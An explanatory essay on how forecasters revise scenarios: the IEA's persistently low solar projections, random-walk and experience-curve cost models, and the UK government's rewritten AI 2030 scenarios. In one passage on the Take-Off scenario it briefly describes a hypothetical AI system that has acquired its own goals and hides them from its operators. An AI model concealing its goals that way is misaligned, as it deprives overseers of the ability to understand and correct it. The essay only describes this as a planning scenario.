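Climate researchers replace their emissions scenarios about once a decade, while the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, revises its energy scenarios every year in the *World Energy Outlook*. Ministries and investors treat the Outlook as a standard reference, and climate researchers often calibrate their own scenarios to it. Yearly revision largely kept its figures for total energy demand accurate, but its figures for solar power were too low in edition after edition from the late 1990s into the 2020s.

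The IEA re-based its solar projections to the latest data every year but mostly left their growth rates alone.

### How the agency builds an Outlook

Each Outlook contains several scenarios. They all start from the same assessment of the present, as IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* explains, and they differ in what the agency assumes about government policies, technology costs and climate targets. The 2026 edition, published in November 2026, has four:

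- *Current Policies* counts only policies that governments had implemented by August 2026.
- *Stated Policies* adds the policies that governments have announced.
- *Net Zero Emissions by 2050* works backwards from a climate goal to the energy system that would meet it.
- The *Additional Response Case* assumes a stronger reaction to the 2026 energy crisis, when the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz cut off much of the Gulf's oil and gas.

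Current Policies and Stated Policies are what researchers call outlook scenarios, because they follow policy as it stands. Net Zero is a normative scenario. Down To Earth's *IEA outlook backs 35% electrification goal* (2026) reports that warming would reach about 2.9°C by 2100 under Current Policies and about 2.5°C under Stated Policies, while under Net Zero it would peak at 1.7°C and fall below 1.5°C by 2100.

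For each edition, the agency updates the starting data and moves the cut-off date for policies forward. It also revises the normative scenario. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that the IEA adjusted its net-zero path again that year because emissions had not fallen as the earlier version required. The list of scenarios changes too, and in 2025 the agency brought back Current Policies after some years without it. Of the four layers of a scenario, the IEA conditions the numbers every year and the storylines often, but it largely leaves alone the framework, which sorts futures by how far governments act.

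### Projected and actual solar

Felix Creutzig, an economist in Berlin, compared the agency's projections with the solar capacity the world built. In *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (2017), he summarises a paper he had just published with colleagues, *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change*. Eight years later, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland checked every Outlook from 1993 to 2022 and described the results in pv magazine, a trade journal. The table combines their figures with those from later Outlooks. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, but a gigawatt of solar panels produces far less electricity over a year than such a reactor because of night and cloud.

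| Outlook | Projection for solar | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Projections for 1998–2010 | Growth of 16% to 32% a year | 38% a year on average |
| 2017 and 2018, New Policies | Additions of roughly 100 GW a year for two decades | 605 GW added in 2025 |
| 2022, Net Zero | Additions peak at 657 GW a year, in 2040 | 605 GW added in 2025 |
| 2025, Current Policies | Additions average 540 GW a year to 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 |
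| 2026, Stated Policies | Output rises from 2,723 to 9,381 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2035 | Not yet known |

The figure for 2025 is the IEA's own count, which pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) reports. (Counts differ. Lopez and his co-authors put additions in 2024 at 593 GW, while the agency's figures imply about 540.)

A difference in annual growth rates has a small effect on capacity in the first year, but it compounds. Over ten years, growth of 19% a year multiplies capacity by less than 6, while growth of 38% a year multiplies it by 25.

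New Policies, in the second row, was the agency's central scenario at the time and the forerunner of Stated Policies. Actual additions in 2025 were about six times as large. The more ambitious scenario in the same editions, which assumed stronger climate policy, had about twice as much solar by 2040 as New Policies, so the world built about three times as much as even that scenario had, fifteen years early. Net Zero, in the third row, is the most ambitious scenario the agency publishes, and by 2025 the industry was within 8% of the highest annual rate in it.

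Like the IEA, Greenpeace underestimated the growth of solar power. Its scenarios were the most optimistic in Creutzig's comparison, but between 2007 and 2010 it expected growth to slow to between 24% and 32% a year, and the industry grew faster than that. Because Greenpeace campaigns for renewable energy, dislike of solar power cannot explain its error.

The newest edition is less cautious. Under Stated Policies, solar output more than triples in ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), which works out at 13% a year. Under Current Policies, it reaches 8,347 terawatt-hours, or growth of 12% a year. But not all the revisions are upward now. In the 2024 edition, solar became the world's largest source of electricity by 2033. In the 2026 edition, it beats coal by only 3% in 2035, so the date when it overtakes coal has probably moved back by a year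 or two.

Yearly revision did improve the projections for coal. From 2006 to 2008, the Outlook showed a massive expansion of coal power, much like the one in RCP8.5. Roger Pielke Jr. notes in The Honest Broker's *Hits and Misses* (2025) that the IEA had substantially cut its coal projection by 2010. RCP8.5 appeared in the scientific literature a year later.

### A new starting point and the same flat line

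The IEA knew each year that solar had grown faster than expected, since it put the new data into its next edition. Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* why this helped so little. He discusses a well-known graph by his colleague Auke Hoekstra that plots the New Policies projections of successive editions against actual installations. Actual installations climb steeply, but each projection starts at the latest observed value and then runs almost flat. Every year the IEA raised the starting point and left the general trend after the first year unchanged.

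Suppose annual solar additions start at 100 GW and grow by 25% a year, while an agency updates its starting figure every year but always assumes zero growth after that. Additions in year 5 would be 305 GW, but the agency's first projection would have put them at 100 GW.

| Edition | Projection for year 5 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100 GW | −67% |
| Year 1 | 125 GW | −59% |
| Year 2 | 156 GW | −49% |
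| Year 3 | 195 GW | −36% |
| Year 4 | 244 GW | −20% |

Each edition comes closer to the true value for year 5 only because it is published nearer to that year, not because the agency's forecasting has improved. If the agency projects five years ahead in every edition, it is 67% too low every time, and the error in gigawatts keeps growing. Re-basing corrects the starting value but not the growth rate, and the error from the growth rate builds up with each year of the projection.

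Re-basing alone would have worked well after the emissions boom of the 2000s, when emissions stayed at the higher level but the fast growth ended. With solar, the fast growth continued for decades, so an agency that also updated the growth rate would have done much better, though it would have risked projecting too much growth. If growth in the invented example had dropped to 5% just after the agency adopted 25%, its five-year projection would have been 2.4 times the actual figure.

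The IEA was right that solar power's growth rate had to fall at some point. Solar panels produced about 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, and if their output grew by 38% a year from there, it would match all the electricity the world generates now in less than eight years. But every edition of the IEA's outlook wrongly had the slowdown begin the following year.

### Whether "not a forecast" is a sufficient answer

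The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, repeated this when he presented the 2025 edition, as PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* (2025) reports. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* (2024) says the outlook for energy "defies a single view on how the future might unfold". On this account, Stated Policies is a conditional forecast of how much solar the world would build if governments did what they have announced and nothing more. Governments often did more. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, and California required its utilities to buy renewable power. When governments do more, the world builds more solar than projected, even though the model may have been right about the policies it included.

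This defence is strong, especially for the normative scenarios. A low solar figure in Net Zero means the modellers met the climate goal in other ways. Lopez and his co-authors think the modellers chose the wrong ones. They say the model behind the Outlook includes only large grid batteries, not those in homes and cars, and makes little use of fuels produced with surplus electricity. Both limitations leave less room for solar. But Lopez and his co-authors aren't neutral judges of how much solar is enough. Their group at LUT has long argued for energy systems that run entirely on renewables, and it puts solar capacity in 2050 at 63.4 terawatts, about four times the highest figure in any Outlook they examined.

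Koomey finds the reasoning behind the outlook scenarios inconsistent. If policy caused the growth of the past decade, he argues, the same policies should go on causing growth. The flat line is also hard to reconcile with falling costs. The price of a mass-produced device falls by a fairly regular percentage each time its cumulative production doubles, and for solar panels the fall has been 20% to 25%. Two decades of additions at 100 GW a year would make panels much cheaper, and buyers normally want more of something that gets cheaper. Koomey guesses that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on how much wind and solar power a grid could take, like those he had found in an American government model in the 1990s.

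The agency has moved away from the view that policy decides nearly everything. In its 2024 edition, it says that energy policies and climate targets are not the only forces behind clean energy, and mentions "strong cost drivers". According to pv magazine, the agency attributed flat solar additions in the 2025 Current Policies scenario mainly to the growing difficulty of fitting solar power into electricity grids, rather than to a lack of new policy.

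The IEA also publishes forecasts in a separate yearly report on renewables, and it can't defend those by saying they are only scenarios. The 2025 report forecast nearly 600 GW of solar additions for that year (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025), and the actual total was 605 GW. This was an easy test, since the report came out in October. The 2026 report will be a harder test. It forecasts about 3,600 GW of new solar over the six years to 2031 (Solarserver, *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt*, 2026), or about 600 GW a year, so the agency is again forecasting that additions will stay at their current level.

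The IEA's latest forecast of a plateau might be right. China built 61% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025 and accounted for about two thirds of the increase over 2024. It has since changed its energy policy, and the IEA expects this to reduce China's share of new renewable capacity. Growth in world additions had already slowed to 12%. Still, the IEA has wrongly forecast plateaus before, so it needs stronger evidence for this one than a forecaster without that record would.

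Many readers ignore the distinction between a scenario and a forecast. *Unpacking IEA's World Energy Outlook 2017*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, described the IEA's New Policies scenario as "a likely global energy trajectory". When the agency brought back its Current Policies scenario in 2025, some readers took it for the most likely future, according to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*. An investor who turned down a solar factory because of the central scenario would have lost the same amount of money if the IEA had called it a forecast.

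Running an old edition's model with the policies that governments later adopted would show how much of the error came from unforeseen policy. If solar still came out too low, the fault would lie in the model. In a related exercise, Creutzig and his colleagues updated REMIND, a model of the world's energy, economy and climate, with the observed growth and costs of solar power, and revised its assumptions about how fast costs fall with experience. Solar then supplied between 30% and 50% of the world's electricity in 2050, depending on how low costs could eventually go. An earlier comparison of models for the IPCC had found 5% to 17%. Because the exercise only projects future growth, it can't show that the revised model would have predicted the past, but it does show how heavily the old results depended on cost assumptions.

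### Moore's law as a random walk

A rival school forecasts the cost of a technology from that technology's own price history and ignores the reasons behind it. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond set out the simplest version and tested it in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They start from a general form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore of Intel observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and many other technologies also improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, most of them much more slowly. If *p* is the cost of one unit and *μ* the yearly rate of change, the law in its exact form is

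*p*ₜ = *p*₀ exp(*μt*)

with *μ* negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Real prices jump around this path, so a forecaster has to decide what the jumps mean. The common choice is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of past prices and treat each deviation as temporary. After a year of unusually high prices, the forecaster then expects prices to return to the line.

Farmer and Lafond treat the deviations as permanent. Writing *y* for the logarithm of the cost, their model is

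*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

where *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year's cost is last year's plus the usual change plus a new shock, and later years inherit every shock. The best forecast therefore starts at the latest observation, wherever the old trend line happens to be. It re-bases automatically. On average this model also forecast better than the straight line, especially over short distances.

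The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. Because the intermediate values cancel out, the average depends only on the first and last points:

estimated *μ* = (*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋ₘ) / *m*

A forecaster who follows this method updates the starting point and the growth rate together every year, which the IEA did not do.

### How the error grows with distance

The model also gives the expected size of the error. A forecast of the cost *τ* years ahead can miss for two reasons. The estimated drift may be wrong, and that mistake repeats every year, so it contributes *τ* times the error in the drift. A new shock will also occur in each of the *τ* years.

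Each shock has variance *K*², so *τ* independent shocks together have variance *τK*². The estimated drift is an average of *m* changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. Multiplying an error by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*², which makes the contribution of the drift *τ*²*K*²/*m*. Adding the two gives

error variance = *K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

For a forecast four years ahead, the bracket is 4 + 16/6, or about 6.7, with six past steps, and 4 + 16/2, or 12, with two. Future shocks add the same noise in both cases, but the shorter record nearly doubles the variance because it gives a poorer estimate of the rate.

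Farmer and Lafond found that solar panels had a drift of −0.10 a year (a cost decline of about 10%) and a *K* of 0.15. With those values, the central forecast is that the price will fall 33% in four years. The band of one standard error on either side, which should contain the result about two times in three, runs from 54% lower to 1% lower if the forecaster has six past steps. With two steps, it runs from 60% lower to 13% higher, so the forecaster can't be confident that the price will fall.

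The second term is larger than the first when the forecast horizon *τ* is longer than the record *m*. Forecasts that far ahead are therefore more uncertain because of error in the estimated growth rate than because of future surprises.

These figures assume that the forecaster knows *K*. Usually *K* has to be estimated from the same short record, which makes the forecast less certain. Relative to the estimated variance, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). For six steps this raises 6.7 to 11.1. The formula holds only for *m* greater than 3, so it can't be used for two steps, and the 12 in the example understates the error.

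### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested a formula for forecast errors against real errors by making hindcasts, which use only the data up to a past year to forecast the years that followed. They collected price histories for 66 technologies, many of them chemicals, along with computer hardware, energy sources, household appliances and some foods. They kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each one, they used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast every later year on record, then moved forward one year and repeated this. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 looked no more than twenty years ahead.

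The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as its simplest version implies. In many of the price histories, a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another, and shocks in the same direction move the cost further from the forecast than independent shocks would.

To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond added a share *θ* of the previous year's shock to each new change. With *θ* at 0.63, the model matched the observed errors across all twenty distances. They chose 0.63 because it gave the best match, which makes the agreement less impressive. The average of the values estimated from the separate histories was 0.25, which statistical tests rejected. The match is still some evidence for the model, because there might have been no single value that fit all twenty distances.

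Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window *m* from 4 to 16, the longest that enough of their histories allowed. This suggests that most of these technologies had fairly stable rates of improvement. Choosing a window when a trend may have broken is a separate problem. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the histories are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

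When a technology improves faster, its costs also fluctuate more around their trend, as measured by *K*. Transistor costs fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year with a *K* of 0.24, while DNA sequencing costs fell at a rate of 0.84 with a *K* of 0.83. Across the 53 technologies, *K* rose by about three quarters as much as the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this and only suggest explanations, such as a trade-off between risk and return in research investment. Whatever the explanation, a forecaster who used the *K* of a slow technology to forecast a fast one would be overconfident.

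They then forecast that, starting from 2013, solar panels would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, with a roughly 5% probability that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. An outlook without probabilities can't include an estimate of how likely that outcome is.

### Wright's law and the effect of production

Moore's law makes cost depend on time alone. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that it depends on experience, measured by the total number of units produced so far. Wright's law is a power law:

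*p* = *a* *x*⁻ᵇ

where *x* is cumulative production, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. Solar panels became about 23% cheaper with every doubling, so 2⁻ᵇ is 0.77 and *b* is about 0.38.

The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice because cumulative production, *x*, grows exponentially in time, which turns Wright's power law into Moore's law. If *x* grows by 30% a year, Wright's law with this *b* gives a cost decline of a little over 9% a year, close to the rate that Farmer and Lafond measured directly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws in hindcasts and found Wright's law only slightly better. When one was far off, the other usually was too, and in the same direction.

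Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. If it slowed to 10% a year, Moore's law would still forecast a 10% annual fall in cost, while Wright's law would forecast about 3.5%. If Wright was right, governments can make the technology cheaper with subsidies that increase production, but if only time matters, they could wait for the price to fall without spending anything. Past data can't show which law is right because production of most successful technologies has grown steadily, and lower prices could also have led to more sales.

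Wright's law also quantifies Koomey's complaint. If a world with 500 GW of solar panels adds 100 GW a year for twenty years, cumulative production rises fivefold and panels become 45% cheaper. A modeller who projects flat additions has to explain why the lower price doesn't lead buyers to install more panels each year.

### Experts, models and the technologies that did not get cheaper

Most forecasts of technology costs come from asking experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared past expert forecasts of what several energy technologies would cost in 2019 with what models such as Moore's and Wright's laws would have forecast from the data available at the time. The models came closer to actual costs overall, but both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the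 technologies. The researchers suggest that policy and markets had changed the energy sector in ways that the earlier data did not reflect. Models that extrapolate from past data will miss such changes, whether progress speeds up or slows down.

Cost forecasts also don't predict how much of a technology people will install, which is the Outlook's main subject. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues handled this with fixed scenarios. They specified a few paths for the world's energy system, including a fast move away from fossil fuels and a future with no such move, and used the cost models to forecast what each would cost. The fast transition was forecast to cost less than staying with fossil fuels, probably by trillions of dollars, because building more solar panels, wind turbines and batteries pushes their costs down. These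 conditional forecasts assign probabilities to the costs but not to the paths. The result assumes that Wright's law is causal, meaning that experience itself lowers costs. If it doesn't, faster building would save much less.

It also depends on choosing technologies that keep improving, and nuclear power did not. In the price histories that Farmer and Lafond collected, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally doubled or tripled, and for several decades American experts forecast costs about three times too low. The IEA has also been too optimistic about nuclear power, though less severely. The Honest Broker shows, using data published by Lopez and colleagues, that real nuclear output has been below every one of the IEA's normative scenarios since 2010, while real solar additions far exceeded them. Because experts were too pessimistic about solar and too optimistic about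 nuclear, no simple correction to all their forecasts would have fixed both.

The random walk can forecast rising costs as well as falling ones, and given several years of nuclear prices, it would have forecast a rise. But the published hindcasts can't show how well it would have done, because Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies for lack of improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol and cane sugar. They made that selection using the full price histories, which no forecaster would have had at the time. They say that their basic results hardly change with the choice of data. Even so, their error bands describe technologies that are known to have improved, and a forecaster looking at a young technology doesn't yet know whether it will improve. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and the first practical solar panels went into orbit in 1958. For some years afterwards,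 neither technology had a price history long enough to show which would become cheaper.

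## Government AI scenarios for 2030, rewritten after three years

The British Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and departments, has written scenarios for AI in 2030 twice, in 2023 and 2026. It kept the target year, the method and most of the structure, and rewrote nearly everything else. Both sets are stated in words and in scores from 1 to 5, which makes them harder to compare than editions of the IEA's solar projections, which are in gigawatts. Nobody can check either set against the outcome yet, but readers can already ask how much of the work done with the first set still holds under the second.

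The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) was already old when it was published in April 2025. The Office had written the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023, and the report was dated January 2024. The scenarios drew on evidence and expert consultations gathered between April and September 2023 for a companion paper on the risks of advanced AI. *AI 2030 Scenarios* warned that parts of it might soon become dated. Each scenario came with a list of turning points in 2025, and almost a third of that year had passed by the time of publication. The Office published a replacement, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June 2026.

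### How 32 combinations became five scenarios

The Office combined expert workshops with General Morphological Analysis, a technique for working out which values of several variables can plausibly occur together. It had four stages:

1. With help from more than 70 experts, the team listed 27 things that matter to the future of AI and are hard to predict. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.
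2. It drew an axis for each uncertainty, with a plausible but extreme outcome for 2030 at either end. The capability axis ran from systems that only respond to prompts, under human oversight, to "initial AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means human-level or better performance at most cognitive tasks.
3. Two ends on each of five axes give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team tested each end against the ends of all the other axes, struck out the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, and had 13 left. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.
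4. The team wrote a narrative for each of the five and replaced the simple high or low outcomes with scores from 1 to 5.

A handful of judgements in the third stage could account for the whole cut from 32 combinations to 13. Five axes give 40 pairs of ends to judge, and ruling out any one pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations. Some unusual pairings still passed the filter. Experts thought high capability fitted best with a few large companies controlling access, yet one of the final five scenarios has the top score for capability and fully open access.

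The experts voted for variety, so the five scenarios are not a sample of the most likely futures. In 2023 the team also deliberately left out any largely favourable future. In both sets, it assumed that the UK government takes no new action, so that departments could add their own policies and see the effects.

### What the Office kept and what it rewrote

In terms of the four layers that van den Berg and colleagues distinguish, the Office kept the framework mostly fixed and rewrote the layers below it. It reviewed the critical uncertainties, decided that they still covered the main unknowns, and announced three changes:

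- It split labour displacement from use, making a sixth uncertainty, because AI can be widespread without replacing many workers.
- It moved constraints, such as shortages of computing power, from access to capability.
- It renamed most of the rest. Safety became security, use became adoption, geopolitical context became global cooperation, and access became distribution and model access.

The narratives and the evidence behind the uncertainties are entirely new, and the Office redrew the ends of the axes. Six axes would allow 64 combinations, but the 2026 report describes the voting and the cut to five only for the original set. Four of the new scenarios have a clear predecessor. The Office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. The table shows the scores on the five axes that appear in both sets.

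| 2023 scenario → 2026 successor | Capability | Access | Safety / security | Use / adoption | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI "Wild West" → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
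| Unpredictable Advanced AI → merged into Take-Off | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| New in 2026: Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Some of the renaming changed what the scores measure. Malicious use moved from the use axis in 2023 to the security axis in 2026. The old safety axis also covered whether AI systems reflect widely accepted social values, which the new axis leaves out. Transformation Economy scores 4 for security because its systems behave as intended but there is still serious misuse of AI by criminals and hostile states. Under the 2023 definition, it might have kept its predecessor's 5. Cooperation is the only one of the five original axes that still measures roughly the same thing.

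An annex to the 2026 report pairs the old and new scenarios and gives reasons for some of the changes. Surprisingly few of these reasons involve new evidence about AI. The Office raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5 because many firms would have to adopt AI before it could displace so many workers, which was equally true in 2023. It lowered safety in Take-Off from 4 to 1 mainly to include the themes of a scenario it had merged into Take-Off. These changes are sensible repairs to the scenarios' design, but a reader who saw only the scores could think they reflected new evidence. The annex also lists the new access score of Slow Burn as 2, while the scenario itself has 3, and omits the fall in capability from 4 to 3 in Transformation Economy.

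### One scenario and its successor

That unexplained fall is worth a closer look, because the two narratives describe AI in enough detail to compare.

| | AI Disrupts the Workforce (2023) | Transformation Economy (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 4 | 3 |
| Range of tasks | Strong at specific tasks after specialised training, and less so in general | Matches an average human at most cognitive tasks, and can do most of what a remote worker does |
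| Best fields | Repetitive work in sectors such as accounting, IT and transport | Far better than experts at software engineering, cybersecurity and mathematics, and writes all code |
| Independence | Needs much less human oversight than before | Works alone towards a set objective, on tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer |
| AI research | Companies compete to tailor models to particular tasks | AI automates a large share of AI research, with diminishing returns |
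| Physical work | Robots and autonomous vehicles disrupt labour markets fairly widely | Robots do some tasks in everyday settings but are uncommon outside industry |

The single score for capability is one point lower in the 2026 scenario, which hides a rise in almost every cognitive ability and a fall in physical ability. In the earlier scenario, data centres can't keep up with demand, so companies turn to narrow systems that need less computing power. In the 2026 scenario, general-purpose systems keep improving and automate whole projects, but progress in physical work is slower. Both scenarios put the heaviest job losses in office work, but the earlier one also includes a breakthrough in robotics, while in the 2026 one employment in physical jobs is comparatively stable.

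The change from "Wild West" to Open Frontier is starker, because capability is the only one of the five scores that changed. "Wild West" had a capability score of 3, and its AI makes convincing long videos, clones voices and writes text that nobody can identify as artificial. In Open Frontier, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in cybersecurity and can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, even though the score is only 1. The Office says it lowered the score to show that the scenario now represents a slowdown.

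### The same score for a different world

In the 2023 set, the ends of the capability axis described kinds of system, from prompted chatbots to AGI. The Government Office for Science now tells readers to interpret a score of 1 or 5 relative to the current state of AI and the time left until 2030, and adds that a 1 for capability still means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". It groups the new scenarios into three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues on current trends or takes off. A capability score therefore depends heavily on the pace of progress after 2026.

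AI Disappoints and Slow Burn both score 1, but they describe very different technology. In AI Disappoints, the older scenario, AI is limited to "call and response". In Slow Burn, AI systems plan work, delegate it to one another, check the results and complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. At the other end of the scale, both reports define AGI as human-level performance at most cognitive tasks, which is close to what now scores 3. The match is rough because the old 5 also required systems that improve themselves and act in the physical world.

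A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose capability had a unit, and the old scale ran from 20 units at a score of 1 to 100 units at a score of 5. The score of a world with *x* units would be

score = 1 + 4 × (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Now suppose the ends change to 60 and 140. A world with 80 units scores 4 on the old scale and 2 on the new one, although nothing about it has changed. A score of 1 means 20 units on the old scale and 60 on the new one. Anyone who knew the ends of both scales could convert the scores, in this case by subtracting 2 from the old score.

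Nobody can do that with the UK scores, because the ends of the axes are defined by paragraphs of text. Climate researchers also re-based their scenarios, but they kept the units, so Gavin Schmidt could still compare the new High scenario with RCP8.5. The Office could have kept its old and new scenarios comparable by asking its experts to score the five old narratives on the new axes. That would have taken perhaps a day and shown how much of each change came from the new scale.

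Moving the bottom of the scale was right, because a scenario in which AI in 2030 only answers prompts is of no use to a department whose staff were already using AI agents in 2026. The problem is that the new positions have the same numbers as the old ones.

### What an old stress test is still worth

Departments across government used the 2023 set to stress-test policies by asking how each would perform in each scenario. Suppose one department tested a rule requiring an official to approve every AI output before anyone acts on it. In a world of prompted chatbots, the rule adds little work because a person is already reading each answer. In Slow Burn, office workers supervise several agents at once and check on them occasionally, so approving every step would use up much of the time the agents save. The rule could therefore pass at a capability score of 1 in the old set and fail at the same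 score in the new one.

A policy's failure in the old scenarios is more likely to hold in the new ones than a pass is. If a plan against fraud failed in "Wild West" because police couldn't handle the number of cloned voices, it will probably fail in "Open Frontier", where criminals have better tools and access is just as open. A pass shows only that the policy copes with the technology in the old scenario. The exceptions are cases where the old scenario was harsher. A transport department whose plans coped with the driverless lorries of "AI Disrupts the Workforce" has already tested them against more physical automation than "Transformation Economy" includes.

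The old set also had no scenario that combined the highest capability with the lowest safety score and tight control over access, as Take-Off nearly does. Of its two scenarios with a capability score of 5, one had fairly safe AI controlled by a few companies, and the other had unsafe AI open to everyone. In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and American companies controls a system that has acquired goals of its own and hides them from its operators. A department that passed all five of the old tests has not been tested against this scenario.

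The old work remains useful if the department recorded why each policy passed or failed and which version of the scenario it used. A table that only lists passes against scenario names or scores is of little use.

### A stall in one set and not in the other

In February 2026, four months before the new UK set, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presented four classes of scenario for 2030 from the OECD. An international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the report. The UK set has no counterpart to the slowest class, in which capabilities in 2030 are largely unchanged.

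| OECD class | UK scenarios that match | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | None | Limits on computing power, data and current methods take effect early and together, and no new method makes up for them |
| Progress slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Computing power runs short, current designs reach their limits, or good data on specialised work is scarce |
| Progress continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Developers keep scaling up existing designs, and improve the algorithms and the software around the models |
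| Progress accelerates | Take-Off | AI automates AI research, and each generation of systems speeds up work on the next |

The causes in the last three rows come from the UK report, which gives them for its own trajectories. The cause of a stall is an inference from the most severe form of the constraints in that report.

The UK's 2023 scenarios did not include an outright stall either. In the AI Disappoints scenario, capabilities had "improved somewhat" by 2030. But if AI stopped improving in 2026, its capabilities would fall within the range of the 2023 scenarios, between their chatbots and their AGI, and below the range of the new ones.

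The bottom of the range rose in two steps that need different justifications. The first, to the level of AI in 2026, required only observation, because those systems exist and, barring a disaster, will still exist in 2030. The CMIP7 designers also relied on observation when they removed climate pathways that needed emissions to fall in the 2020s. The second step, to a level substantially above that of 2026, depends on a forecast that progress will continue for some time.

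The evidence for that forecast is good. According to the Office, improvements come from separate sources, including larger training runs, newer training that teaches models to reason before they answer, more computing power when models are used, and more efficient algorithms. Capabilities would stay at their current level until 2030 only if all of these stopped producing gains at nearly the same time. The Office also argues that even if progress slows a great deal, companies will find new ways to build existing models into products. This argument is weaker, because a better product built on the same model mostly increases adoption rather than capability.

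Other parts of the report, however, give reasons to expect slower progress. Growth in computing power may slow, public human-written text may run out before 2030, and the design behind current models may have fundamental limits. Computing power also depends on Taiwan, which makes over 90% of the most advanced chips. Yet in both of the slow scenarios progress slows only "after 2028", so every scenario in the set includes at least two more years of rapid progress. The IEA made the opposite mistake with solar power, putting the slowdown in the year after each edition. A set of scenarios that included both an early slowdown and a late one would avoid both mistakes.

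The range of scenarios is also lopsided. The Office included Take-Off, in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually everything from 2029, but left out a stall, without arguing that Take-Off is more plausible. It says the scenarios should be "stretching", but they cover very fast progress more fully than very slow progress. It also assumes in every scenario that neither regulation nor public backlash prevents the developments it describes, which excludes a halt imposed by governments.

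Removing the old bottom end therefore reflects evidence, but leaving out both a stall and an early slowdown looks more like confidence in a recent trend, even though that trend has good support. Adding the missing case would take little work, and it matters to anyone whose budget depends on AI. The report predicts that AI will become the main source of growth in British productivity, and a Treasury planning on this would need to know what happens if the gains don't arrive. Such a test would fit the report's own guidance, which suggests examining shocks in which a trend that everyone expects to continue does not.

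### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

The Government Office for Science says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the scope of its work. It describes the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, as distinct from risk, because even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It argues that this uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". It adds that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, since the real future will include elements of several and could move from one to another.

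Overlap between scenarios is a problem for anyone who wants weights that add up to 100%, though an analyst can get round it by asking which scenario the world will resemble most. The claim about data fits poorly with what the Office did. Three years of data settled whether AI would remain a prompted chatbot, and the Office changed the bottom of its scale as a result. Data can make some scenarios for 2030 less likely long before then, even if it can't settle everything.

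The Office also uses judgements of likelihood to choose its scenarios. It replaced AI Disappoints because AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". In 2023 it classed superintelligence, meaning AI that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at every task, as a "wildcard" that was possible by 2030 but not likely. Most of that wildcard now appears in Take-Off, one of the five main scenarios, in which automated research sets off rapid self-improvement and AI overtakes human experts at nearly everything. These changes imply that the Office thinks slow progress has become less likely and very fast progress more likely. It may well be right, but without numerical probabilities nobody can tell how far its view has moved or score its accuracy afterwards.

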